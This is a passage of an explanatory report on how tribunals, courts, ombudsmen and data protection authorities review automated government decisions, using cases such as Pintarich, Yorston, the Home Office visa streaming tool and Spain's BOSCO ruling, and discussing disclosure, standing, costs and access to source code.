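# How courts and tribunals have handled challenges to automated government decisions

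## Automated decisions and the bodies that review them

An automated decision is a decision about a person made wholly or largely by software, which may follow fixed rules or apply a model learned from past cases. Often an official still formally decides and the software supplies only a score, flag, summary or recommendation, an arrangement lawyers call decision support. Governments now routinely use both. A 2025 article in the barristers' magazine Counsel reports that a minister told the British Parliament in March that year that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the country's main benefits, had deployed 58 automations, and that they had handled 44.46 million claims.

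People who challenge automated government decisions mostly have to rely on law that judges and legislators made with human officials in mind. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, found no specific legal framework there for automated decisions by the state in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025). The New Zealand Law Commission described a similar gap when it opened its own inquiry, in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

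### Four kinds of software

Fixed-rule software applies conditions that people wrote in advance. It might refuse a claim if savings exceed a limit, and otherwise subtract a share of earnings from the award. The same facts always produce the same answer, and a programmer can find the line of code that produced it. The system that calculates monthly payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, works this way. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make benefit decisions, or take steps towards them, though Counsel points out that it presumes a human remains responsible for the computer.

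A statistical risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as commit fraud. Analysts typically choose the variables, and past cases determine how much weight each one gets. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a tool called the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative to give every housing benefit recipient a risk score, and then sends local councils a list of claimants to review. Some American courts consult COMPAS, a score of reoffending risk, when they sentence people.

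Machine-learning models often produce scores too, but a training program derives the formula by adjusting the model until its outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes one such system. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, and the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score. DWP mixes in requests from a control group, so the employee does not know whether the model selected a given request. By DWP's own figures, the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

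DWP maintains that a human makes every payment decision. But in the same record it compares delays on flagged requests with delays on those "approved automatically", so a human seems to be involved only when some control has selected the request. The National Audit Office reported in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that the model was the only machine-learning model DWP had deployed, with four more in development and testing.

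The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses generative AI (a large language model) to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In the pilot described in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than officials without them. Specialists checked every summary before officials used it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

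That level of checking did not last. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, and *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that Home Office experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris (2026) responded to such concerns by saying that decision-makers must read all the evidence anyway. A bad summary does little harm if they do, but if they rely on the summary instead, an omission can influence a refusal even though the software formally played no part in the decision.

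### One refusal, five reviewers

Nora, an invented applicant for a means-tested benefit, cleans offices and is paid every four weeks. A learned model flags her claim, so it goes to an official. A separate fixed-rule program has calculated her income from a calendar month in which she was paid twice. It treats that month as typical, which nearly doubles her apparent earnings. The official sees an income above the limit and refuses the claim. The refusal letter gives the income figure but doesn't mention the model or the program.

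A claimant's first step after a refusal is usually internal review, in which another official of the same agency looks at the claim again. This reviewer has the agency's files and can replace the refusal with a new decision, but one who only reruns the program will get the same result. The Law Commission notes that internal reviews determine many more social security, immigration and tax claims than tribunals and courts do. For most people who complain, internal review is probably the only review they get.

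If it fails, Nora can appeal to a tribunal. Tribunals of this kind carry out merits review, which means they decide the case afresh and can replace the agency's decision with their own. Nora brings her payslips and explains that she is paid every four weeks, and the tribunal does the calculation itself. It can reach the right answer about her without examining the program. That is a great strength, but the error stays in the program, so the next cleaner paid every four weeks will face the same calculation unless the agency chooses to fix it. The tribunal may never consider the flag. For its own model, DWP offers the standard appeal against the payment decision and no separate process for challenging the model.

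A court in judicial review asks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court judge Philip Sales (2025) says this covers whether the agency had the legal power to decide in this way, whether it followed a fair procedure and weighed the right considerations, whether the official exercised real discretion or followed a policy blindly, and whether the result was within the range of reasonable responses.

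Nora's best argument is that the statute does not let the agency count income the way the program does. If the judge agrees, the court can cancel the refusal and send the claim back to the agency, but it will not normally award her the money. The court's reading of the statute will also apply to everyone in her position. Courts expect people to use an available appeal first, so many claims like hers never reach court.

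In British judicial review, the judge depends largely on the agency for evidence. In most civil litigation, each side must give the other its relevant documents, a duty known as disclosure, or discovery in the United States. In judicial review, the court ordinarily does not order disclosure, hears no live witnesses and admits little expert evidence. It relies instead on the duty of candour, which requires a public body to explain fully and frankly how it reached its decision, even if the explanation damages its case. A claimant challenging an automated decision therefore learns about the program largely from the people who run it. The claimant must also apply promptly, and within three months at most unless the court extends the time.

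American lawyers would put several of her complaints under due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, including notice of what the state intends and a chance to be heard, before the state takes away liberty or property. The bare letter would be an obvious thing to challenge, although a first-time applicant might have to show that she was already legally entitled to the benefit.

A constitutional or human rights court starts from the right at stake, such as privacy or equal treatment. Some countries have a separate court for such cases, while British judges apply the European Convention on Human Rights themselves. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints once national remedies have run out. Judges usually decide whether the interference with the right is proportionate, meaning that the aim justifies it and it goes no further than needed.

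Such a court would focus on the law behind the flagging model, the data the agency collects about all applicants, and any figures on who gets flagged, rather than on Nora's payslips. Depending on the country, it can strike down the law, refuse to apply it or declare that it violates a right, but Nora would still need somebody to recalculate her benefit. In 2020, a Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, after this kind of review.

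The fifth reviewer, a data protection authority, is a regulator that checks whether the agency handled her personal data lawfully, including whether her income record was accurate and whether a person had any real part in the refusal. Unlike a court, which relies on the parties to bring material, the authority can usually demand documents and inspect systems on its own initiative. It can order the agency to correct data or stop using it, and in many countries it can impose a fine, but it cannot grant the benefit. *Adjudication of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Cases* (Kiesow Cortez and Maslej, 2023) covers rulings by administrative authorities alongside court judgments in its survey of European and American disputes. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) adds the ombudsman, who investigates complaints of bad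 administration and can usually only recommend a remedy.

### Expertise, capacity and evidence

To review a decision meaningfully, these bodies need the expertise to understand the system, the capacity to hear enough cases, and the ability to obtain and test evidence. Alshehri studied the documents of British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen and found three obstacles: a lack of transparency, which limits the evidence available to reviewers, a lack of expertise, and a gap in regulation. Capacity also matters because software repeats its mistakes, so a single fault can lead to many cases.

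Checking Nora's income calculation takes very little expertise. Given the statute, the payslips and a plain description of the rule, a judge can do the arithmetic by hand and see where the program departs from the law. Reviewing the fraud flag is much harder. To say whether the model treated her fairly, somebody has to know which past cases it learned from, what counted as fraud in them, where the agency set the threshold, and how often the model wrongly flags honest people. In older statistical methods, as Sales explains, people choose the variables and can point to the weight of each one. A learned model finds its own patterns, without a similar account of what each variable contributes.

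Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, uses researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between three causes of opacity: the owner keeps the system secret, people cannot read the code, or the process is too complex for any human to follow. A court order can deal with secrecy and an expert witness can explain code, but complexity may have no remedy. Sales suggests that when a public body cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and require a human official to make it again. The 2025 lecture omits that presumption and discusses the milder step of shifting the burden of explanation to the authority.

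Rule-based systems are not always easier for courts to review than learned models. A judge may struggle to understand a benefit program with thousands of interacting rules, and a court can rule against the use of a very sophisticated model simply because no statute authorised it.

Capacity becomes a problem when one fault affects thousands of people, as in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts. If each person has to appeal separately, the tribunal must make the same correction thousands of times, and those who never appeal get nothing. A class action, called a representative proceeding in Australian law, allows one lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint. The Administrative Court, which hears judicial reviews in England and Wales, has no formal process for examining claims about the same algorithm together. Sales proposes that judges pick pilot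 cases or borrow techniques from group litigation.

Evidence about an automated system is of little use to a litigant if it arrives after the deadline for a claim. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, is studying what information litigants need about these systems and when they need it. Access to that information can also be unequal. DWP withholds the advances model's architecture and most details of its training data under an exemption in freedom of information law. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, saw classified material and was assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but it could not publish the details.

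Counsel, citing the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that DWP's analyses found statistically significant disparities by nationality in which claimants the model refers and in the outcomes of those referrals. Both findings can be true, because a model that never receives a person's nationality can still produce different results by nationality if other facts about the claim correlate with it. A claimant would need the data to check, but has only the watchdog's assurance.

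Lawyers disagree about how far existing law can handle challenges to automated decisions. Sales thinks judicial review already has many of the tools and that courts can adapt the rest case by case. The Law Commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions. Some scholars go further, arguing that a ruling on one person's case is the wrong way to correct an error built into a whole system.

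## Finding out that a computer decided, and getting a hearing

A person can challenge the use of automation in a decision only if she knows about it. Nora, whose refusal letter didn't mention software, would probably argue about her wages and never ask how the agency had picked her claim for checking. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) quotes the researcher Joanna Redden as observing that people often learn of such a system only after it has gone wrong or become a public controversy.

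### Learning that software was involved

The decision letter is the obvious place to tell people that a computer decided their case. British data protection law requires them to be told only when software makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, so involving an official can remove the duty. France and Canada have compulsory transparency rules under which agencies notify the people affected, and Public Law Project (2023) urged a parliamentary committee to copy them.

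If an agency doesn't disclose that it used software, lawyers have to guess whether it affected a client's case. Leslie's *Automated state decision-making* offers barristers techniques for working this out, which suggests that agencies don't reliably tell people. Asking the official may not help, since DWP prevents its staff from knowing which requests for benefit advances its model selected.

A freedom of information request is the next option. A British public body normally has 20 working days to answer. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, then complain to the regulator, and finally appeal to a tribunal. The deadline for judicial review can easily pass in the meantime. The answer may also go out of date. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision-making risks to fairness* describes how researchers obtained details of the manual review attached to one tool, but an internal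 change of procedure then made those details outdated.

Public registers are supposed to spare people this work. In Britain, public bodies use a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) to describe a tool and how they use it, and the completed records are published on a government website. Government policy, not statute, has required central departments to complete the template since 2024. DWP's ATRS record on the advances model shows how much an agency can leave out.

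The official register is incomplete, but nobody outside government can say by how much because there is no full list to compare it with. The Public Law Project's own register held 55 tools from across the public sector in 2025, while DWP alone has 58 automations. The counts aren't directly comparable, since an automation may only move data between systems, but they suggest that outsiders see a fraction of what exists. In *Missing Pieces*, published in October 2026, the Public Law Project concluded that people still cannot scrutinise or challenge decisions affecting their rights because the existing ways of finding out about automation are inadequate.

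Even a complete register would show only that an agency uses a fraud model, not whether the model had flagged a particular person. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) proposed that agencies link to the register wherever a tool affects people, so that they learn of it before the decision. Public Law Project's *Around the world in AI regulation* goes further by recommending a statutory duty to publish records and individual notice to anyone whose decision involved automation. Individual notice would help a litigant most, because she would learn that the software was used in her case.

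From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations covered by federal privacy law, including government agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies that they use software to make, or heavily influence, decisions with serious effects on people, Mondaq reports. The policies must also describe the kinds of decision and personal data involved. Lawyers and journalists will be able to look there, but few benefit claimants will read a privacy policy. A bill from the independent MP Kate Chaney would go further and require agencies to tell people that they used automation. According to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

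### Whether there is a decision to challenge

A person who finds out that a computer decided their case may still be unable to challenge the outcome in court. Judicial review usually requires a decision or some exercise of public power, and an agency may argue that a computer's output is neither.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by three judges of the Federal Court of Australia, began with a debt of about A$1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. Joseph Pintarich's accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) to cancel the interest, and Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed a lump sum by telephone. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February 2015 "it will all be over and done with". Celantano noted that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich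 asked for the arrangement in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

Celantano entered some information into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter, under a deputy commissioner's name, agreeing to accept $839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano did not read it before it went out. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The ATO then refused to cancel most of the interest, demanded about $345,000 more, and later told him that it had issued the letter in error.

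Pintarich argued that the ATO had used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, and could not decide the question again. All three judges agreed that the letter naturally read as a full settlement, but Pintarich lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so large a sum. The majority accepted that people might see the result as unfair, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

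Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought it would happen more often as officials came to rely on automated systems. He wrote that the expectation that a human mind reaches a conclusion before an agency announces it was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the agency had acted within its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Pintarich would have won on that test, because Celantano was doing his job, had the authority to cancel the interest, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. If an agency could disown such a letter because of what its officer privately thought, nobody could rely on what it sends out.

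Kerr's argument is stronger than the majority's. The majority's test makes the agency's own officer the main witness on whether the agency has bound itself, and the recipient cannot check what that officer was thinking. The court also had little evidence about the software. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter, and nobody showed the judges which template he had used.

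The ruling is narrower than it may sound. The software in *Pintarich* printed words the officer had not intended, but it made no decision about the interest. Unlike most people in these disputes, who want to overturn an unfavourable decision, Pintarich wanted to hold the agency to a favourable letter. The majority also accepted that its test might not suit every issue. If a court applied that test to a refusal issued entirely by software, there would be no mental process, and so arguably no "decision" for the purposes of the main Australian judicial review statute. A claimant could still rely on the courts' separate power to make orders against federal officers, which does not depend on that word, but would first have to argue about which route was open.

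The ruling in *Pintarich* remains in force. Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the court refused because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success. Such a refusal does not endorse the majority's reasoning.

Legislation can avoid the problem. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells Australian officials who commission new laws that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make administrative decisions. The law must also name a responsible person by position, typically by treating the system's decision as that person's own. Such a clause removes the need to look for a mental process, but it covers only systems that Parliament has authorised to decide. It would not cover a template that prints the wrong sentence.

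The New Zealand courts faced a similar argument in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026). Allan Yorston, who represented himself, asked the Ministry of Justice for a report of his criminal convictions in November 2023. Software compiles these reports from the courts' case management system. In Yorston's report, every conviction showed the sentencing date, because the program overwrote the original date once a judge had passed sentence. A related report also dated two offences to 2006 instead of 2004. Yorston believed that officials had falsified his record, and that older versions, which included convictions an appeal court had quashed, had made him lose work and counted against his family.

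New Zealand's High Court, where judicial review cases start, held that it had no jurisdiction. It reasoned that using software to fill in a report was "essentially mechanical", so there was no decision and no exercise of public power. By then the ministry had also sent Yorston a corrected report.

The Court of Appeal disagreed about jurisdiction. The ministry had adopted the system, ran it and was ultimately responsible for its accuracy, and the police and sentencing judges relied on its data every day. The court therefore concluded that producing the reports was an exercise of executive power and "must be amenable to review". The judges wrote that when an act is mechanical, the question is how far review should go, not whether it is available.

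Yorston still lost. The court dismissed his appeal as moot because he had already obtained the corrections he asked for, and it rejected the claim of deliberate falsification. It left open how far review should go. The law firm Simpson Grierson, in *Automation under review*, concludes that the court did not finally decide the point about jurisdiction either. In July 2026 the Supreme Court of New Zealand, also in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), refused a further appeal. It described the Court of Appeal as having found the reports open to review and did not question that finding. Later courts will probably follow the finding, although the result did not depend on it.

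No court examined the program either. The ministry called the fault complex and technical, and dealt with Yorston's report by deleting the column of conviction dates. The Court of Appeal considered the cause of several errors in two reports from the same system a "more pressing issue", but the parties had not argued the point and the government's lawyer could not help the court with it. Other people's reports from the same software may still show the wrong dates.

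The two cases do not directly contradict each other, because the Australian judges asked whether an official had used a particular power, while the New Zealand judges asked whether a court may look at what a ministry's software produced. But they start from different principles. Under *Yorston*, the agency is responsible for its system's output whatever its staff had in mind, which would have helped Pintarich. Estonian courts start from the same principle as *Yorston*. *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (Nyman-Metcalf, 2026) describes disputes over tree-felling permits in which people complained that AI had made the decisions. The court held that the forestry authority remained responsible for a decision's legality and justification even if a computer program had proposed it.

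### Who can sue, by when, and at what cost

A claimant also needs standing, which means enough connection to the dispute for the court to hear her. English judges require a "sufficient interest" and usually accept that a campaign group with expertise in the subject has one. Dutch law allows organisations to sue on behalf of general interests, as the groups that challenged SyRI did. French associations took the family benefits algorithm directly to the country's highest administrative court.

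Other systems require a claimant who is personally affected. In an American federal court, the claimant must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. German administrative courts generally require claimants to assert a breach of their own rights. The European Court of Human Rights usually hears claims only from victims, and Britain's Human Rights Act has the same rule. An English campaign group may therefore be able to argue on its own that a tool breaks equality law, but need an affected person to join the case to argue that the tool violates the right to privacy.

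A victim requirement is especially hard to meet in challenges to risk scores, because someone whom a model has flagged may never learn of it, and may be unable to show that the flag led to the refusal. The agency can also end an individual's case by correcting that person's record, as happened to Yorston, whereas an organisation challenging the whole scheme keeps its case until the scheme changes. But the organisation has no payslips to compare with the computer's figure, so it depends even more than an individual does on what the agency discloses.

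People who don't know they have grounds for a challenge may miss the deadline. The three months for an English judicial review run from when the grounds for the claim first arose, whether or not the claimant knew of them. A judge can extend the time for a claimant who had no way of knowing, but the claimant has to ask and may be refused. When an agency newly applies an old policy to someone, that person can usually count the three months from then, which helps individuals more than groups. Australia's main judicial review statute generally allows 28 days from receipt of the written decision. New Zealand has no fixed general limit, which may be why Yorston could go to court in 2024 over records of convictions from 2006 to 2008.

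A British benefit appeal costs nothing to bring, and a claimant who loses doesn't pay the agency's lawyers. Judicial review is far riskier financially, because the loser usually pays both sides' legal costs. According to Public Law Project's *Price tag*, published in May 2026, people earning more than about £32,000, the threshold for legal aid, often drop valid claims for fear of the bill. Of the 36 practitioners surveyed, more than three quarters had seen clients give up arguable cases because of costs. The sample was small, but it included lawyers who had acted for public bodies as well as for claimants.

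A court can cap what a claimant might owe, but generally only in public interest cases and only after it has given permission for the claim to go ahead, so a claimant who is refused permission has no such protection. Even successful claimants often recover no more than 75% of their costs, which leaves them to pay at least £10,000 of a £40,000 bill. If the public body gives way before the claim starts, the claimant recovers nothing for the legal work that persuaded it.

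These rules push challenges to whole systems towards charities and people on legal aid. Most individuals are better off with a tribunal appeal.

### The visa-sorting tool

The best-known British challenge to a sorting algorithm never reached a hearing. From 2015 the Home Office used what it called a streaming tool to sort visa applications into green, amber and red, with red applications getting the closest scrutiny. Officials made the final decision on every application, so the tool was decision support, and the Home Office maintained that it only allocated work. The government's borders inspector described the tool in a public report in 2017, which gave outsiders a starting point for looking into it.

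The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, brought a judicial review in 2020 with the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued that the tool treated applicants from a confidential list of nationalities as riskier, and that this was race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which counts nationality as part of race. They also alleged a feedback loop in which past refusals raised a nationality's risk rating, the higher rating brought its applicants more suspicion, and that suspicion led to more refusals, which raised the rating again.

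In early August 2020 the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August, to redesign the process, and not to use nationality in the meantime. It did not accept the allegations.

This was close to complete success for the claimants, who had stopped the tool within months without risking a loss on a technical point or having to pay the government's costs. Future applicants also benefited, and sooner than they could have from a judgment. People who had already been refused gained much less, because no court had found the sorting unlawful. Each of them would have had to prove the discrimination from scratch, probably after the deadline had passed.

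No court decided whether an agency can defend a discriminatory flag by pointing to the official who decides afterwards, a question that keeps coming up. No judge tested the alleged feedback loop either, so the next claimant cannot cite findings about it, and the Home Office designed the replacement without a ruling on what had been wrong with the original. English courts can decide a case that has become moot if there is a good public reason, but they prefer short points of law that affect many people and need little investigation of the facts. Disputes about how an algorithm behaved rarely meet those criteria.

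Charities can't reasonably be expected to refuse a victory in order to create a precedent. But a government agency can choose which cases to fight, and if it concedes the strongest claims, the courts will be left with the weaker ones. Leslie reports that people affected by these tools are routinely unable to use the justice system to contest decisions, largely because they cannot get the information they need. The Public Law Project is now mapping the judicial reviews that have involved automation, and interviewing the lawyers and organisations behind them about how the available information affected their choices. Interviews may be the only way to learn from cases that ended with a letter from the government's lawyers rather than a judgment.

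## Obtaining the code, the data and the documents

A claimant who gets a case into court still has to show what the software did, but the agency or its supplier usually holds the evidence. Asking for "the algorithm" is too vague, because different records prove different things.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules or specification | What the agency wanted the program to do | Whether the program does it |
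| Source code, the human-readable instructions behind the program | What the program does with the data it receives | What data it received about this person |
| Weights in a scoring model | How much each fact moves the score | Whether the score predicts anything |
| Input data | Whether the agency had the person's facts right | How the program used them |
| Test results | How the program handled the cases somebody chose to test | Faults nobody looked for |
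| Error logs | Which faults the agency or supplier knew about, and when | Whether a fault affected this person |
| Contracts | Who controls the system and what the agency can demand from the supplier | How the system works |
| Internal legal advice | What officials knew about the legal risk | Whether the decision was lawful, which the court decides for itself |

Nora might need only the specification to challenge her income calculation. If it tells programmers to add up the wages received in a calendar month, her lawyer can compare that instruction with the statute. If the specification is correct, the fault may lie in the code, and she would need the version that ran on the day she was refused.

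Code would help her much less against the fraud flag, because the program that runs a learned model can be short and ordinary. The useful evidence is in the model's weights, the past cases used to train it, and the records of whom it flagged and what officials then found.

Sometimes the record needed to explain a decision doesn't exist. *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, by Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, describes the early operation of the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens could stay in Britain after Brexit. The Home Office sent an applicant's name, date of birth and national insurance number to the tax and benefits departments, and a program used their records to look for continuous residence. The applicant saw a pass, a partial pass or a fail. The Home Office did not keep records of the automated checks, so nobody could later work out how the program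 had reached a particular result, even with the complete source code.

### Disclosure and the duty of candour

In ordinary civil litigation, judges can enforce disclosure and penalise a party that withholds documents. This power mattered in the British Post Office cases. The Post Office had pursued branch managers for shortfalls that appeared in Horizon, its accounting software. When the managers sued as a group, they asked for the Known Error Log, a record of faults kept by the supplier, Fujitsu. The Post Office at first disputed that the log was relevant and questioned whether it existed. After the log was disclosed, it helped the managers prove to the High Court in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls.

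A claimant has to know what to ask for, and a case can end before the claimant gets the important documents. People affected by Robodebt settled their first class action without documents that later helped them win a second settlement.

In British judicial review, the claimant normally has to rely on the duty of candour to get information from the government. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards cite a 2002 Court of Appeal judgment that places a "very high duty" on central government to help judges understand the facts. The duty applies even before a judge has given permission for the claim, so a frank answer can show the claimant early whether the case is strong or not worth pursuing.

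The weakness of the duty of candour is that the agency decides what is relevant. An official who has seen only the software's output can honestly give a wrong account of how it works. The duty also doesn't normally override the confidentiality of legal advice, so a claimant may never learn that the agency's own lawyers had doubts.

A judge can order disclosure in judicial review if a fair decision requires it. In *Tweed v Parades Commission* (2006), a dispute over restrictions on a march in Northern Ireland, the House of Lords held that a claimant need not first show that the public body's account is inaccurate. It sent the disputed documents to the judge, who would decide what the claimant could see. That approach suits software less well than a handful of reports, because a judge reading code alone would probably not recognise the important line.

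Tomlinson and his co-authors expected claims about automation to change how judicial review handles evidence. An automated decision has no official whose reasoning the court can examine, so they predicted that claimants would turn to records of the design process, call more technical experts, and use data protection law to get information. They also argued for a tailored approach to the burden and standard of proof. Such an approach may matter more than any new right to documents, because a claimant who must prove a fault in a system she cannot inspect will usually lose.

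### When one side can run the model

Sometimes a claimant can read a model but cannot run it. In *Eisai v NICE* (2008), a drug company wanted to check the calculations behind advice restricting the use of its Alzheimer's drug in the National Health Service. NICE, the public body that assesses medicines, had given those it consulted a read-only copy of its spreadsheet. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a fully working version, because the company could not properly test the model's reliability without changing the inputs and seeing the results. The model supported a human decision, but the same problem arises when software calculates the result.

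In May 2017, the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, considered a challenge by an environmental group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, to permits that the province of Noord-Brabant had granted to livestock farms. Farms needed these permits for activities that could deposit nitrogen on protected habitats. Under a national nitrogen programme, provinces relied on software called Aerius to calculate the deposits when they granted permits.

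The court warned that a program like Aerius can become a black box for people who want to contest a decision, because they cannot check how the program reached its result. That puts them at a disadvantage against the government in court. The judges therefore required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind Aerius in full, on time and on their own initiative, so that outsiders could have them checked and the court could review the permits.

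The Council of State decided the case on nature conservation law, not transparency. After referring questions to the EU Court of Justice, it held in 2019 that the nitrogen programme could not justify permits because its ecological assessment was inadequate. The duty to publish from the transparency ruling still applied after the programme ended. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court had already applied similar reasoning to automated property valuations for tax.

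The duty is especially useful because it applies before anyone asks, so a neighbour of a proposed farm doesn't have to guess which document might contain the error. But the court did not require the source code to be disclosed, so a program could still depart from its published assumptions without outsiders noticing.

Italian judges went further by treating an incomprehensible process as a reason to overturn its results. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to permanent posts across the country. Nobody could explain the assignments to teachers who complained that they had been sent to distant provinces, or to types of school they had not put first, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted.

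Italy's Council of State, the country's top administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019. It accepted that software could make such assignments and saw advantages in using it for large numbers of standard decisions. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. It held that people must be able to know who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it uses, and that this must be explained in language they can understand. A judge must also be able to review it fully. The court found the procedure defective because nobody could understand how the algorithm had distributed the posts.

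The teachers did not have to find the faulty line of code, which makes this a powerful remedy for people without technical help. But it does not assure them that they would be posted closer to home if the calculation were done properly.

In further rulings that December, the same court rejected the argument that software suppliers' confidentiality could justify secrecy. It reasoned that a company providing tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with that power. In 2017, an administrative court in Rome had already ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of a related program for transfers between provinces.

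### BOSCO and freedom of information

Freedom of information requests have an advantage over disclosure because they require no lawsuit and usually no personal stake. The dispute over BOSCO, a Spanish program, shows what these requests can achieve and how slow they can be.

Electricity companies use BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable consumers. A company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns one of three results: the applicant qualifies, she doesn't, or the check could not be completed. It gives a reason only in the last case. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, found that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. According to FSFE (2026), a European campaign group for free software, Civio wanted the code so that it could confirm what applicants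 had told it and look for other faults.

In September 2018 Civio asked the energy ministry for the technical specification, the test results, the source code then in use and any other documents that would explain the program. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council regarded as intellectual property. The ministry then handed over an analysis of the program's functions and a set of test cases.

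Civio lost in two courts. In 2021, the first court thought these documents were enough to show how BOSCO worked. It also reasoned that a public authority, not the program, took the decision, and that a disappointed applicant could appeal. The appeal court agreed in 2024. Both courts relied heavily on a report from the government official whose unit managed BOSCO. He warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach connected databases, including records of disability and gender-based violence. The appeal judges pointed out that Civio could have offered its own technical evidence to dispute this.

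Spain's Supreme Court reversed those rulings on 11 September 2025. Its judgment, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), treats access to public information as a constitutional right that officials can restrict only after weighing the interests on both sides. The lower courts had not weighed them.

The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO. But copyright mainly exists to reward creators and help them recover their investment, and those reasons have little force when the state writes a program to carry out its own public functions. The ministry could reduce the risk of misuse, for example by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential or use it only for agreed purposes.

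The Supreme Court could not reopen the factual finding that disclosure increased the security risk, but it could reject the conclusion that this risk justified withholding the code. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that releasing source code makes the weaknesses of any application more serious. The judges reasoned that if that general risk were enough, no public program's code could ever be released. Outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses in time to repair them, and the government had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. The government's lawyers had called BOSCO merely auxiliary, which helped the court conclude that any security risk was confined to a narrow operation.

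The Tribunal Supremo held that the documents Civio already had, which described the program's functions, were not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the instructions matched the legal rules. An error in an automated system is repeated across many decisions, and refused applicants received no reasons that might reveal one. The court also noted that no independent authority checked such programs.

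This reasoning is far more convincing than the lower courts' reliance on individual appeals. An applicant who hears only that she does not qualify can hardly identify a mistake in the program, and a successful appeal would not reveal how many other people the mistake had affected. The argument is strongest for fixed rules, though, because Civio can compare BOSCO's instructions with a regulation. There is no equivalent legal text for checking a model that learned its patterns from past fraud cases.

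Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) presents the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. That reading is fair but incomplete. The court held only that access to source code may sometimes be necessary, and it decided this case by weighing BOSCO's particular purpose and risks.

After winning the case, Civio reported that it was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. In August 2026, the judgment was still the last entry in the public case file in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, which suggests that the dispute over delivery had not produced a result by then. That month, the Digital Freedom Fund's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* described Civio's preparations for new requests based on the ruling, including requests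 about social security and public employment algorithms.

Delay of this kind is common in Spain. Civio counted 324 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which central government had failed to comply with transparency rulings, and another 942 at regional and local level. A charity can keep a case going for seven years, which is too long for someone who needs help with this winter's electricity bill.

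### The right to an explanation of the logic

The data protection right of access is more useful to an individual. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about her. The organisation must normally answer within a month and normally can't charge a fee. Nora could use the equivalent British right to find out which income figure the agency recorded. She could also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR.

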